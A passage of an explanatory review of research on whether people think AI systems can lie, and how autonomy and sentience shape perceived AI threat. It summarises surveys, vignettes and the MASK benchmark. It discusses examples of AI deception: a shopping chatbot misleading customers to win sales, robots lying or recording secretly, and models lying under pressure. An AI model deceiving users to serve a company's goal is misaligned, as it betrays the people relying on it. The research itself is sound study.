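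Shevlin thinks that calling a language model deceitful is appropriate only if the word picks out a stable pattern across many situations. By that standard, one flattering remark about a poem proves very little. If the chatbot praised every weak poem that a user claimed to have written, but criticised the same poems when they were attributed to a stranger, then on Dennett's theory we would have good reason to say that it knew the poems were weak and was flattering people. A follower of Fodor would still want to know whether anything inside the model represented the poems as bad.

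## Whether people say a machine can lie

Most people will judge whether a machine has deceived someone by what it did, without first debating what counts as a belief, as philosophers might. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, the philosopher Markus Kneer (2021) tested these judgments with a short story about a hotel receptionist who misleads a guest. Some participants read that the receptionist was a man, and others that he was a robot.

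### The receptionist experiment

Ken works at the front desk of a London hotel. He knows that Mary, the manager, does paperwork in her office on Monday afternoons and doesn't want to be disturbed. One Monday a guest asks to speak to her. Ken thinks she is in her office but tells the guest, "The manager is currently not in the hotel."

In the human version, Ken was an experienced employee. In the robot version, he was an advanced robot, driven by artificial intelligence, that could make its own decisions. Kneer also varied whether Ken's statement was true. Mary either was in her office, as Ken thought, or had just gone out on an errand without his knowing. In the second case, Ken meant to say something false but told the truth by accident. In an older experiment about human speakers, 70 percent of participants still called such a statement a lie.

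Kneer registered the plan in advance, including the rules for excluding people. He recruited 399 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. After he removed those who failed a check, answered too fast or were not native English speakers, 333 remained, with an average age of 42. Each read one of the four versions and answered yes or no on whether Ken lied, whether he intended to deceive the guest and whether he actually did. They also rated how much blame Ken deserved from 1 to 7.

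Kneer gives the percentages for lying in the text. Those for intention and actual deception follow from the published regression coefficients.

| Version | Intended to deceive | Lied | Actually deceived the guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, false statement | 83% | 92% | 98% |
| Robot, false statement | 85% | 92% | 97% |
| Human, accidentally true | 97% | 75% | 16% |
| Robot, accidentally true | 78% | 64% | 18% |

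When the statement was false, people judged the robot almost exactly as they judged the man. Each of those two versions had only about 95 participants, so the experiment could have missed a real difference of around ten percentage points. Blame did not differ significantly between the man and the robot either. Participants blamed both less when the statement turned out to be true, just as people who mean harm often get less blame when they cause none.

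Kneer concludes that, in this context, the ordinary concept of lying applies to artificial agents in the same way as to humans. That is a little too strong for the version in which Ken accidentally tells the truth. Most participants saw an intention to deceive in both the man and the robot, but the share was 97 percent for the man and 78 percent for the robot, a statistically significant difference. The guest was told nothing false in that version, so only Ken's intention could be deceitful, and some participants seem to have been less willing to attribute that intention to a robot.

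When Ken's statement was false, slightly more people said that he lied than said that he intended to deceive. Kneer suggests that some participants read the statement as an "indifferent lie", told without caring whether the hearer believes it. Ken may just have wanted the guest to go away. The gap was about as large for the man as for the robot, so it probably has nothing to do with machines.

### A deceptive intention without much agency

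Participants in the 26-entity study rated all four robots low on agency, but about 85 percent of Kneer's participants said that a robot intended to deceive someone. If the same people would give both answers, they can rate a machine low on agency and still think it capable of deceit.

Kneer did not ask for agency ratings, so this comparison is between different people judging different machines. But the two judgments are compatible, because Ken's lie takes very little of the planning and self-control that the agency score measures. He has to know where the manager is, have a reason to keep the guest away from her, and tell the guest something else. A four-year-old who denies eating the biscuits does much the same, and few people would rate a four-year-old highly for planning.

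People also gave the Diplomacy program Cicero a far lower agency score than an adult, even though they had just read that it deceives. Researchers who want to know whether people expect a chatbot to deceive therefore have to ask about deception directly.

### What the story told participants

Participants in Kneer's experiment read that Ken, a robot, knew the manager's habits and thought she was in her office, and that she did not want to be disturbed. They had to infer only that he meant the guest to believe something false, and it is hard to see what else he could have meant. The experiment therefore tests whether people refuse to draw this conclusion because Ken is a robot, and most do not.

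Someone who catches a real chatbot in a false statement has much less information. The customer in the headphone shop sees only the claim that the rival's headphones are not water-resistant, with no narrator to add that the chatbot thinks they are. Kneer's result doesn't measure how often the customer would suspect a lie.

The motive in the story is also largely the manager's, since Ken protects her afternoon and gains nothing himself. People who say he intended to deceive may think of him as a loyal employee, and need not believe that the robot has interests of its own.

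No one seems to have repeated the experiment directly with a chatbot. Kneer called for replications in other contexts and with other methods, and gave chatbots that spread false claims about politicians or products as one reason to care about machine deception. The nearest later test, *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), concerns irony. Participants read replies that did not fit the conversation, each labelled as coming from a human or an AI, and said why the speaker had given them. They chose misunderstanding 455 times for the AI and 177 times for the human, and irony 634 times for the AI and 842 times for the human. They also chose politeness less often for the AI (40 times against 102), though this difference just missed statistical significance.

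Like lies, irony and polite insincerity require a speaker to say one thing while thinking another. When no narrator reported what the AI was thinking, people were more likely to assume that it had made a mistake, though irony was still the more common explanation for its replies. I expect people to interpret a chatbot's false statements in a similar mix of ways, and to assume error more often than they would with a person.

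### Whether participants meant it literally

Participants may have used "intend" only as a figure of speech. Kneer has some evidence against this from earlier experiments with Michael Stuart, in which people ascribed knowledge to artificial agents in moral situations. Those participants could choose a weaker option, "knowledge" in quotation marks, but most didn't. Someone could still literally think that a robot knows where the manager is while speaking figuratively about what it intends.

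Kneer also cites a finding that people shown a painting by an AI were sometimes willing to call it art, but not to say that the AI wanted to make a painting or made one intentionally. If "intend" were just a convenient word for anything a machine does, they should have used it for painting too. People evidently have some standard for when a machine intends something, and Ken's lie met it.

The blame ratings also suggest that participants meant their answers literally. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, people who perceived more mind in an AI were more likely to blame it, so if participants saw Ken's intention as a figure of speech, they should have blamed the robot less than the man. They did not blame it less, although a small lie to a hotel guest gives people little reason to blame anyone.

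Kneer also replies to philosophers who think robots cannot have intentions. Kneer says they may be right by a demanding standard, but people's everyday understanding of minds determines how they judge robots and deal with them. This is a good reason to study people's judgments, but it doesn't settle whether those judgments are correct.

### Three robots that mislead people

Ken's lie was a minor convenience for his manager. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) wrote stories with more at stake for *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* and gave one to each of 498 Prolific participants.

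In one story, a robot helps to care for Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. She asks when her husband will be home. The robot knows he died about three years ago and that reminding her may be painful. It tells her he will be home soon. In another, a robot housekeeper in a holiday rental secretly records video while cleaning. In the last, a robot that has no feelings helps a colleague carry a couch and says it will be really sore tomorrow. The colleague is concerned and tells it to stop.

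| What the robot did | Called it deceptive | Not sure | Deceptiveness, 0 to 100 | Approval, −100 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lied to Maria | 55% | 22% | 62.4 | 22.7 |
| Recorded in secret | 73% | 20% | 78.3 | −74.6 |
| Complained of soreness | 55% | 23% | 60.4 | −39.3 |

Only 55 percent called the lie to Maria deceptive, although the robot knew the truth and said the opposite. This is far below the 92 percent who said Ken lied, but the questions differed. Rosero's team offered "not sure" as an answer and asked whether the behaviour was deceptive, a word some people may reserve for harmful acts. On average, participants approved of what the robot told Maria. When asked how they would justify it, 64 people mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing her feelings. The study had no version with a human carer, so we can't tell whether people would have judged a nurse more harshly.

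Some participants objected that a robot is not the kind of thing that can deceive. In answer to the same question, 14 of the 169 people who read about Maria mentioned the robot's programming or said that it could not deceive. So did 25 of the 161 who read about the secret recording and 46 of the 166 who read about the complaints of soreness. Almost as many in the last group (44) said the robot complained because it wanted to bond with its colleagues. They had already read that the robot talked to workers to foster relationships, which prepared them for this explanation, and asking people to justify an action invites them to look for a reason behind it.

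The recording story got the highest deceptiveness rating, but 111 participants also named the owner or manager of the house as a deceiver. Someone can call a robot's behaviour deceptive and still think the robot is no more to blame than a hidden camera. Answers to Kneer's question about intention are therefore better evidence of what people believe about a machine than ratings of how deceptive it was.

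### ChatGPT users and "banal deception"

Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024) conducted an early survey of people's real encounters with false answers, published as *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*. They borrowed the term "banal deception" from the media scholar Simone Natale. As they use it, the term means almost the opposite of strategic deception. A system can deceive in this sense without any motive, goal or plan, because people take what it produces at face value.

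The survey covered 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States. All of them had said in a screening questionnaire that they had received deceptive responses, so the survey cannot show how common the experience was. Participants picked the kinds they had met from a list:

| Kind of response | Participants who had met it |
|---|---|
| Oversimplified | 54% |
| Outdated | 47% |
| Factually inaccurate | 40% |
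| Misleading in what it implied | 27% |
| Fabricated | 16% |

Half had received such responses while using ChatGPT for research. Afterwards, 54 percent kept using it, 39 percent used it less and 7 percent stopped. About 21 percent held ChatGPT itself responsible, and half held its designers responsible.

Few people would ordinarily call an oversimplified or outdated answer deceit. The researchers chose the categories, and participants who ticked "outdated" were not necessarily accusing ChatGPT of deceit. Most participants used ChatGPT about once a week. Their experiences also date from an earlier period, and one person complained in an interview that its information stopped in 2021.

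Zhan and colleagues' interviews with 12 of the participants in early 2024 are more informative about intention. Nine interviewees said that ChatGPT lacks consciousness and does not deceive intentionally. An engineer at a robotics company said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." The other three thought that ChatGPT tries to put together an answer that sounds right, whether or not it is accurate.

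These people had accepted the word "deceptive" for ChatGPT's answers when they joined the study. Most of them evidently meant that the answers had misled them, or could have. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this view is among users, but it contrasts sharply with responses to the hotel story, where nearly everyone said that the robot lied.

### Whether a chatbot's false statement can be a lie

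Philosophers who deny that chatbots lie disagree about what chatbots lack. Some think chatbots can't lie because they don't make assertions. To assert something is to put it forward as true, and an article in The Conversation argues that ChatGPT offers no assurance that what it tells us is true and cannot take responsibility for it, so it can produce false statements but not lies. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the premise that language models cannot learn causal relations. It argues that understanding other minds requires understanding causes, and that without an understanding of other minds, language models cannot perform speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as promising or asserting. Anyone who thinks language models do learn causal relations will reject this argument.

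Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, and that people who talk to one are playing a game of make-believe in which the words have meaning. On this view, "it lied to me" could be true within the game, much as it is true within *Othello* that Iago lies. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds weighty considerations both for and against the view that chatbots make assertions. As a compromise, it proposes treating them as "proto-assertors", which do something short of full assertion.

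Other philosophers focus on belief. *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) argues that ChatGPT cannot lie because it has no contact with the world and so does not know what truth is. At most it could take truth to be whatever occurs most often in its data. It can still mislead people, for example if its data are unreliable, but it cannot do so on purpose.

A related view is that chatbots are indifferent to truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter can ignore it. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* applies the idea to language models because they produce text one piece at a time and nothing in the process checks whether the text is true. On this view, a chatbot is indifferent to truth even when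 its answer is correct. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Frankfurt's bullshitter wants to hide the indifference from the audience. If a chatbot has no intentions, it can't be hiding anything, so it isn't a bullshitter in the full sense either.

The indifference view would also be wrong about any model that has a settled answer to a question but gives a different one when it has a reason to. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests for this. It treats the answer a model gives when under no pressure to deceive as the model's belief, provided its answers to related questions agree. It then puts the model under pressure and compares its statement with that belief. The benchmark uses the traditional definition of lying, so a model that says something false because it is misinformed counts as inaccurate but honest.

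Followers of Dennett and followers of Fodor again disagree about whether such a consistent answer counts as a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) address this question in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, arguing that language models satisfy key requirements of several theories of what it takes to represent the world.

Defining deception without mentioning beliefs or intentions is one way to avoid the dispute. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) calls a model's output deceptive if it conveys the opposite of a truth available to the model, and if a trusting reader who acted on it would help the model fulfil its instructions. By this definition, the shopping chatbot deceives a customer if it has instructions to sell the company's headphones and says the rival's pair is not water-resistant when its catalogue correctly says that it is. It does not deceive the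 customer if it is repeating an error in the catalogue and has no better information.

The definition gives a clear answer in both cases, but it may count too many things as deception. A chatbot that misread the right catalogue entry could produce the same sentence, which would help the sale just as much. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects to behavioural definitions partly because they do not consistently separate deception from error. Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, asks for more than a useful falsehood, requiring that the system be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. This raises the question of whether a goal a company gives a chatbot can count as the chatbot's own.

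### Where ordinary judgments fall

The judgments of Kneer's participants come closest to the definition of lying in *The MASK Benchmark*. They were told what the robot thought and heard it say the opposite, and most judged that it had lied. Few can have believed that only a conscious being or a morally responsible person can lie, unless they thought the robot was one.

The people Zhan and colleagues interviewed sound more like the philosophers who deny that ChatGPT lies. Three of them thought that it aims for an answer that sounds right, so they had come up with something like the indifference view on their own. The interviewees' judgments are compatible with those of Kneer's participants if both groups think that a machine lies when it knows a statement is false and means to mislead, and that ChatGPT usually doesn't know when its statements are false. A programmer who deceives people in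 everyday life would then be a separate matter from a program that makes mistakes.

But most of the interviewees gave a lack of consciousness as their reason, and that would presumably excuse Ken as well. A new experiment could test how much this reason affects people's judgments. Participants could read that the shopping chatbot told one customer, who had already bought the rival's headphones, that they were water-resistant, and a minute later told another customer, who was still choosing, that they were not. A lack of information would no longer explain the false answer. People who had only doubted that the chatbot knew the truth should then be more willing to call the answer a lie, while people who think that lying requires consciousness should not change their minds.

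## Autonomy, feeling and perceived threat: the vignette experiments

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat and colleagues found that people's sense of threat depended more on whether an AI governs itself than on whether it can feel. We might expect feeling to matter more to people who excuse ChatGPT because it lacks consciousness, as most of the users Zhan and colleagues interviewed did. Pauketat and colleagues ran three pilot studies with 374 people and four preregistered experiments with 2,702, all Americans from Prolific.

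The experiments had to use vignettes, short written descriptions of an invented case, because nobody knows how to build an assistant that certainly has feelings. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), which uses vignettes to study reactions to unrequested AI help, points out that they let researchers vary one factor without building the whole system.

### Four versions of Corion

In the first pilot, 124 people defined "autonomy" and "sentience" in their own words. They associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. In the second, 100 people ranked capacities by how well they fitted each word. The capacities for autonomy formed a compact set that included self-control, making one's own choices and changing one's goals. Those for sentience were more mixed, mainly pleasure, pain and moods,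 but also self-awareness and human-like intelligence. Free will appeared under both words, so many people's idea of a sentient being includes some autonomy. The last pilot tested the descriptions on 150 people.

All the descriptions were of Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. Participants read seven statements about it and an example involving a cool breeze:

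| | With the capacity | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Corion turned itself on when the breeze came, decided to read about wind and heat instead of doing calculations, and kept reading for a long time | Corion could not turn itself on, and stayed off until someone needed a new calculation |
| Sentience | Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content long afterwards | Corion felt nothing and never noticed the temperature |

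Experiment 1 (254 people) varied only autonomy, and experiment 2 (256 people) varied only sentience. Experiments 3 (741) and 4 (1,451) combined the descriptions, so Corion had both capacities, one of them or neither. In every version, participants then read about Corion's working day. It went well until the afternoon, when the boss said Corion was being blamed for a mistake and had to work overtime while its colleagues stopped work.

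Participants rated Corion from 0 to 100 on perceived autonomy, which included deciding its own goals; perceived sentience, which included feeling pain; and general mind perception, which covered both thinking and feeling. They also answered questions about robots and AIs in general on scales from 1 to 7. Two of these scales measured moral consideration, one covering how people should treat AIs and the other whether fairness applies to them. The perceived harm scale measured threat, defined as whether AIs may harm people, including future generations. The last scale measured support for banning advanced AI.

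### What each description changed

The effects below are Cohen's d. The values for experiments 3 and 4 are approximations calculated from the published F statistics, using d ≈ 2√(F/N), where N is the number of participants. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Autonomy, exp. 1 | Autonomy, exp. 3 | Autonomy, exp. 4 | Sentience, exp. 2 | Sentience, exp. 3 | Sentience, exp. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
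| General mind perception | 1.47 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 2.14 | 2.48 | 1.96 |
| Rating of the other capacity | 1.30 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.64 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Moral treatment of AIs | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.24 | n.s. | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | n.s. | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Perceived harm from AIs | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.32 | n.s. | n.s. |
| Support for bans | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. | 0.30 | −0.15 | n.s. |

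Sentience raised general mind perception far more than autonomy did, partly because several of the questions asked about feelings, and participants given the sentience description had just read that Corion has them. Pauketat and colleagues combined 42 effects from all the experiments and found a larger average for sentience (0.90) than for autonomy (0.70). Both averages include the very large effects on ratings of mind, so neither can be read as an effect on perceived threat.

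The second row of the table is a fairer comparison. When people read that Corion could feel, for example that it could enjoy a breeze, they also rated it as more autonomous, and this effect was larger than the effect of autonomy on perceived sentience. The effect persisted in experiments 3 and 4, where the text also stated whether Corion was autonomous. People who read that Corion could not act independently still rated it as somewhat more autonomous if they also read that it could feel.

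Both capacities raised moral consideration for AIs. In experiment 4, participants gave AIs the least consideration when Corion had neither capacity, but only a little more when it had both than when it had one. The overtime may have contributed to the effect of sentience, because an assistant that can suffer has more reason to object to working late.

### Why feeling raised threat only once

Threat followed a different pattern, with autonomy raising perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it and sentience doing so only in experiment 2. The effects were small. In experiment 1, perceived harm rose by about half a point on the seven-point scale, and in experiment 4 the effect only just reached significance. Also, two effects don't necessarily differ just because one is significant and the other is not. The case for autonomy depends on the consistency of its effect across the experiments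 and the clear contrast with the effect of sentience in experiment 3.

The most likely explanation for experiment 2 is that participants assumed a sentient Corion would also act for itself, since the text did not describe its autonomy. Those who read about a sentient Corion rated its autonomy about 37 points higher than the others did, and may have found it threatening for that reason. In experiments 3 and 4, the text specified how autonomous Corion was, and sentience no longer raised perceived harm. An exploratory analysis of experiment 4 also gave some preliminary support to the idea that perceived autonomy leads to perceived harm.

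A rough calculation suggests this may be only part of the explanation. In experiment 1, a difference of 63 points in perceived autonomy went with a rise of 0.48 points in perceived harm. At that rate, a difference of 37 points would produce a rise of 0.28, but the rise in experiment 2 was 0.52. The estimates are imprecise, so the gap could be due to chance. Pauketat and colleagues also mention that experiment 3 ran after ChatGPT had changed the news about AI, and that its explicit labels, "autonomy" and "sentience", may have clashed with how people usually understand the words. They removed the labels in experiment 4, but sentience still had no detectable effect on perceived harm.

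The assumption that machines with feelings act for themselves may also explain why most people surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues thought AI would be more dangerous if it had subjective experience.

A feeling machine could still disturb people in a way that questions about harm do not measure. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (2026) argues that people expect machines to have some agency, because machines are built to compute and plan, but see the ability to feel as a defining feature of humanity. A person might find Corion's pleasure in the breeze eerie without expecting Corion to hurt anyone.

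### Governing itself and having something to gain

An AI might seem threatening because nobody controls it, because it has something to gain, or only when both are true. Experiments 3 and 4 distinguish the effect of autonomy from that of the capacity for pleasure and pain, which is one way of having something to gain. Autonomy made Corion seem more threatening whether or not it could feel, and there was no sign that combining the two had any extra effect.

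But the autonomous Corion has goals of its own even when it feels nothing. It stops doing calculations because it would rather read about wind. Its description combines freedom from control with a private goal, so the experiments cannot show which one participants found threatening. An assistant that turned itself on every morning to do exactly the work its owner wanted would have the freedom without the private goal. Participants could also have expected harm from an autonomous AI because nobody would be there to correct its mistakes.

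An older experiment with robots is similarly ambiguous. Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots that were supposedly either autonomous and able to disregard human commands, or able only to follow them. People who saw the autonomous robots thought robots in general were a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to human identity. They were also more opposed to robotics research, whereas reading about an autonomous Corion did not increase support for bans. A robot that can ignore orders is both independent and potentially disobedient, and either trait could worry people.

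A more direct test of having something to gain is to vary whose interests an AI serves. Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, did this with ShopWise, which recommends products in a shopping app, and ChatBanker, a chatbot in a banking app. The assistant either needed instructions or information from users or could manage without them. It also aimed to maximise either the users' interests or those of the company behind it. Participants then rated how far such technology made them worry about society, from 1 to 7:

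| Experiment | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Serves users | Serves the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShopWise, 400 Americans | 2.66 | 3.31 | 2.82 | 3.16 |
| ChatBanker, 400 Americans | 2.98 | 3.19 | 2.80 | 3.35 |
| ShopWise, 797 Americans and Chinese | 2.76 | 3.24 | 2.51 | 3.48 |

The experiments mainly measured belief in conspiracy theories about AI, such as that governments or corporations use ShopWise to collect personal information to control society. Greater autonomy and serving the company each increased these beliefs in all three experiments. There was no general sign that either factor mattered only in combination with the other. Whether ShopWise served the company had a much larger effect on the Chinese participants than on the Americans.

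People therefore seem to react separately to an AI that needs no instructions and to one that works for someone else's benefit. The ChatBanker results don't show that autonomy matters less for chatbots, because the description of high autonomy barely changed how autonomous participants thought ChatBanker was (3.56 against 3.04 out of 7). The description of its aims had a larger effect, moving ratings of how well its interests matched the users' from 2.28 to 5.06. Autonomy also had a narrower meaning here than in the Corion experiments. Zhao and colleagues note that their description of it raised the possibility of privacy invasions, so people may have been reacting to an app that gathers data without asking.

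In both apps, the party with something to gain is a company. A customer could distrust ChatBanker just as they would distrust a leaflet from the bank, without thinking that the chatbot wants anything. Corion has a goal of its own, but its interest in wind hardly threatens anybody. Neither set of experiments includes an AI whose own goal conflicts with the user's, which is what perceived self-interest means. Researchers could add one by comparing two versions of the Corion vignette, one where it reads about wind after finishing the user's urgent calculations and one where it reads about wind instead of doing them.

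### What makes a language model seem to act for itself

A narrator told readers about Corion's goals, but people have to judge a real language model's goals from how it comes across. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) examines which impressions go with the belief that a model acts on its own intentions. The 758 respondents in Malaysia, nearly all aged 18 to 23, imagined asking a chatbot such as ChatGPT for advice on moral dilemmas about subjects including abortion, consent and religion. They rated how human-like, alive, intelligent and likeable such chatbots seem. They also rated the chatbots' agency (self-directed intentions that go beyond programming) and morality (the ability to tell right from wrong).

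The figures below are standardised coefficients. A value of 0.333 means that respondents who scored one standard deviation higher on a feature scored a third of a standard deviation higher on the outcome, with the other features equal.

| Impression of the chatbot | Agency | Morality, apart from agency |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | 0.333 | n.s. |
| Human-like | 0.145 | n.s. |
| Intelligent | n.s. | 0.198 |
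| Likeable | n.s. | 0.209 |

Respondents who found chatbots clever were no more likely to think that chatbots have intentions of their own, although they did think them better judges of right and wrong. Those who found chatbots lively and responsive were more likely to think they have intentions. Perceived agency was modestly associated with perceived morality (0.277), as it was in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*.

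The strongest result, the link between seeming alive and having agency, is partly due to how the study defines its terms. It describes a system that seems alive as one capable of acting from its own volition and intentions, which is close to what its agency scale measures. The survey also cannot show which impression came first, because someone who already thinks a chatbot has intentions may find it livelier for that reason. All four impressions together explained 21 percent of the variance in agency, so most of the variation between people comes from other factors.

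An experiment with live conversations casts doubt on how much a chatbot's manner alone affects people's judgments of its agency. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes the work, which Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao carried out with 447 people in China. Participants talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that was either warm, with emojis and expressions of care, or formal and efficient. The chatbot then responded to a moral dilemma, either accepting harm to one person to save more people or refusing to cause harm. Participants rated its moral agency, which here included the ability to make intentional choices and be accountable for them.

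Neither style made much difference by itself. But when lives were at stake, people attributed more moral agency to the formal chatbot, particularly if it recommended trading one life for several. That recommendation may look more like a deliberate choice than following a rule does, and a formal tone may suit such a choice better.

*The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that an immoral act by a chatbot assistant increased its perceived negative moral agency, the judgment that it acts immorally. This judgment is closer to suspicion than a general rating of moral agency is, because the general rating also goes up when people think a chatbot gives good advice.

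### From Corion to an everyday chatbot

The vignettes show how people react once they accept that an AI is autonomous, but not how many users believe this about ChatGPT or what would persuade them.

The descriptions were also far more forceful than most evidence people encounter in everyday life. In the longer trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used a warm chatbot for four weeks differed from those who used a cold one by only 11 points in how conscious AI seemed to them. If everyday use changed perceived autonomy by as much, and threat rose with it at the same rate as in experiment 1, perceived harm would increase by less than a tenth of a point. Even if the link between autonomy and threat is real, it could explain little of the public's growing worry about AI.

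Pauketat and colleagues give ChatGPT as an example of an AI that is autonomous but not sentient, and acknowledge that people find it harder to imagine one that is sentient but not autonomous. Yet a chatbot that waits for a question also resembles the non-autonomous Corion, which stays off until someone needs a calculation. Users may differ in how autonomous they consider the same program, depending on whether they ask it for a recipe or let it work through their email unsupervised.

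Conversations can give people some of the same impressions as a vignette. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, reports an experiment by Alessia Telari and colleagues in which 163 people in Italy chatted with a language model for eight minutes. People who chatted with a warm, empathetic version thought it more capable of emotion than people who chatted with a factual or default version did. Testing autonomy in the same way would require a chatbot that appears to follow its own agenda. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that a chatbot might give that impression if it switched by choice between the roles of assistant and friend.

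Wording in the news could have a similar effect, and researchers can study it without inventing an assistant. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* compares rewritten articles about AI in which a system either "is crafting" content or "is being used to craft" it. The second wording allows for a person using the AI for a purpose, instead of presenting the AI as the one acting.

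The questions need to change as well as the materials. Corion's readers rated the harm that AIs in general might do, but someone can fear AI's effect on future generations and still trust the chatbot they use every day. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) asks participants about the agent they have just used. Its trust questionnaire includes whether the agent is deceptive and whether participants are suspicious of its "intent, action, or output". But that quoted wording combines suspicion of a motive with doubt about accuracy, so a user who only expects mistakes could agree with it.

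## What players expect of a language model in a strategic game

Economists often infer people's beliefs from how they play games for money, because players who misjudge an opponent usually earn less, whereas people who wrongly call a chatbot selfish in a questionnaire lose nothing. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a guessing game against each other and then against ChatGPT and Claude. The students tended to expect more skill from the chatbots than from people, and some also expected more cooperation.

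### The guessing game

Three players each pick a whole number from 0 to 100. The target is two thirds of the average of their numbers, and whoever is closest to it wins £3. Players who tie share the prize equally. If the numbers are 20, 40 and 60, the average is 40 and the target is about 27, so the player who picked 20 wins.

A good guess depends on what the others will guess. Someone who expects the others to pick at random, and so to average about 50, might pick two thirds of 50, or 33. Someone who expects the others to think of this might pick two thirds of 33, or 22. Further steps lead to 15, then 10, and eventually zero. (In a group of three, a player's own low number also pulls the average down, so the ideal first step is nearer 29 than 33.)

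A stricter argument also leads to zero. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 67, and nobody has a good reason to guess higher than that. If nobody guesses above 67, the target can't exceed 44, and so on. Barak and Costa-Gomes count 11 such steps before only zero remains. Zero is the game's Nash equilibrium, which means that if everyone picks it, nobody gains by switching alone. If all three players picked zero, they would get £1 each. If one of them switched to 9, the average would be 3 and the target 2, and that player would get nothing.

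Most people guess well above zero, and against such opponents a guess of zero can lose. If three players pick 0, 20 and 50, the target is about 16 and 20 wins. A very low guess therefore suggests that the player has specific expectations about the opponents.

### Guesses against people and against chatbots

The experiment took place in April 2024. Most of the students studied quantitative subjects other than economics, and they learned no results until the end.

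| | Against two people | Against ChatGPT and Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Average guess | 29 | 23 |
| Players who chose zero | 3 (4.2%) | 11 (15.3%) |
| Average guess, leaving out zeros | 30.5 | 27.2 |

Half of the students guessed lower against the chatbots than against people, by 18 points on average. About 38 percent guessed higher, by 7 points on average.

Everyone faced the chatbots after the human opponents, so some students may have understood the game better by then. To check this, Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the one session in which the human version came first, before students had practised on other versions. The difference between the average guesses fell to 4.1 points and was no longer significant. The share of zeros still rose from 5.6 to 16.7 percent, but this increase just missed significance. The evidence for more zeros is a little stronger than the evidence for lower guesses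 overall, but it depends on a few people.

Many of those people were strong strategic reasoners. The researchers identified them partly through a two-player version of the game, in which the lower number always wins, so zero cannot lose. To qualify, students had to choose zero in at least one such contest, respond correctly when they knew their opponents' numbers, and make a choice that fitted their own predictions about other players. About 36 percent of the strong reasoners chose zero against the chatbots, compared with 10 percent of the other students. This difference also just missed significance, and the paper is inconsistent about the group's size, which is 12 in the main text but 17 in this comparison.

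The chatbots did not meet the students' expectations. When the researchers gave the task to ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, both picked 50. Any lower number beats two guesses of 50, so a student who reasoned one step ahead earned the same £3 as one who reasoned all the way to zero. Newer models may fit the expectation better. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, current models tend to lose such games by playing "too smart", because they overestimate how logical their human opponents are.

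### Why players chose zero

After playing against the chatbots, the students explained their choices in writing. Of the 11 who chose zero, six referred to the chatbots' ability to reason, for example by working through the steps or knowing similar tasks. Four expected the chatbots to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize, and one expected them to cooperate at least with each other.

Because of the prize rule, a player might choose zero under either expectation. If the chatbots reason their way to zero, the player has to choose zero as well to get a share of the £3. If the chatbots want to share the prize, all three players need to pick the same number. Any number would work, but if everyone planned to pick 25, one player could switch to 24 and take the whole £3, whereas nobody can undercut zero.

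Barak and Costa-Gomes were surprised that students gave cooperation as an explanation, because the players cannot increase the prize by working together. Strong reasoners gave it too, so it probably did not come only from misunderstanding the rules.

The students who expected the chatbots to reason their way to zero must have assumed that the chatbots would try to win. In the headphone example, the equivalent is believing that the assistant has a goal in the exchange, though not necessarily its own. The rules set the prize as every player's goal, so a student could expect a chatbot to play for £3 without thinking it wanted money.

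Another possible reason for choosing zero is that it beats any two opponents who pick the same number above zero, and ties with them if they pick zero. With two guesses of 50, for instance, the target is about 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. A student who expected ChatGPT and Claude to give the same answer could therefore safely choose zero, even without expecting that answer to be clever. Two people are less likely to pick the same number, which could explain why fewer students chose zero against them. No student clearly gave this reason in the reported explanations, but the one who expected the chatbots to cooperate with each other may have had something similar in mind, and may even have suspected them of joining forces against the human player.

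The instructions called the opponents "advanced language models", which may also have influenced the students. A student with no opinion of chatbots could have taken this as a hint that the opponents would play well.

### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

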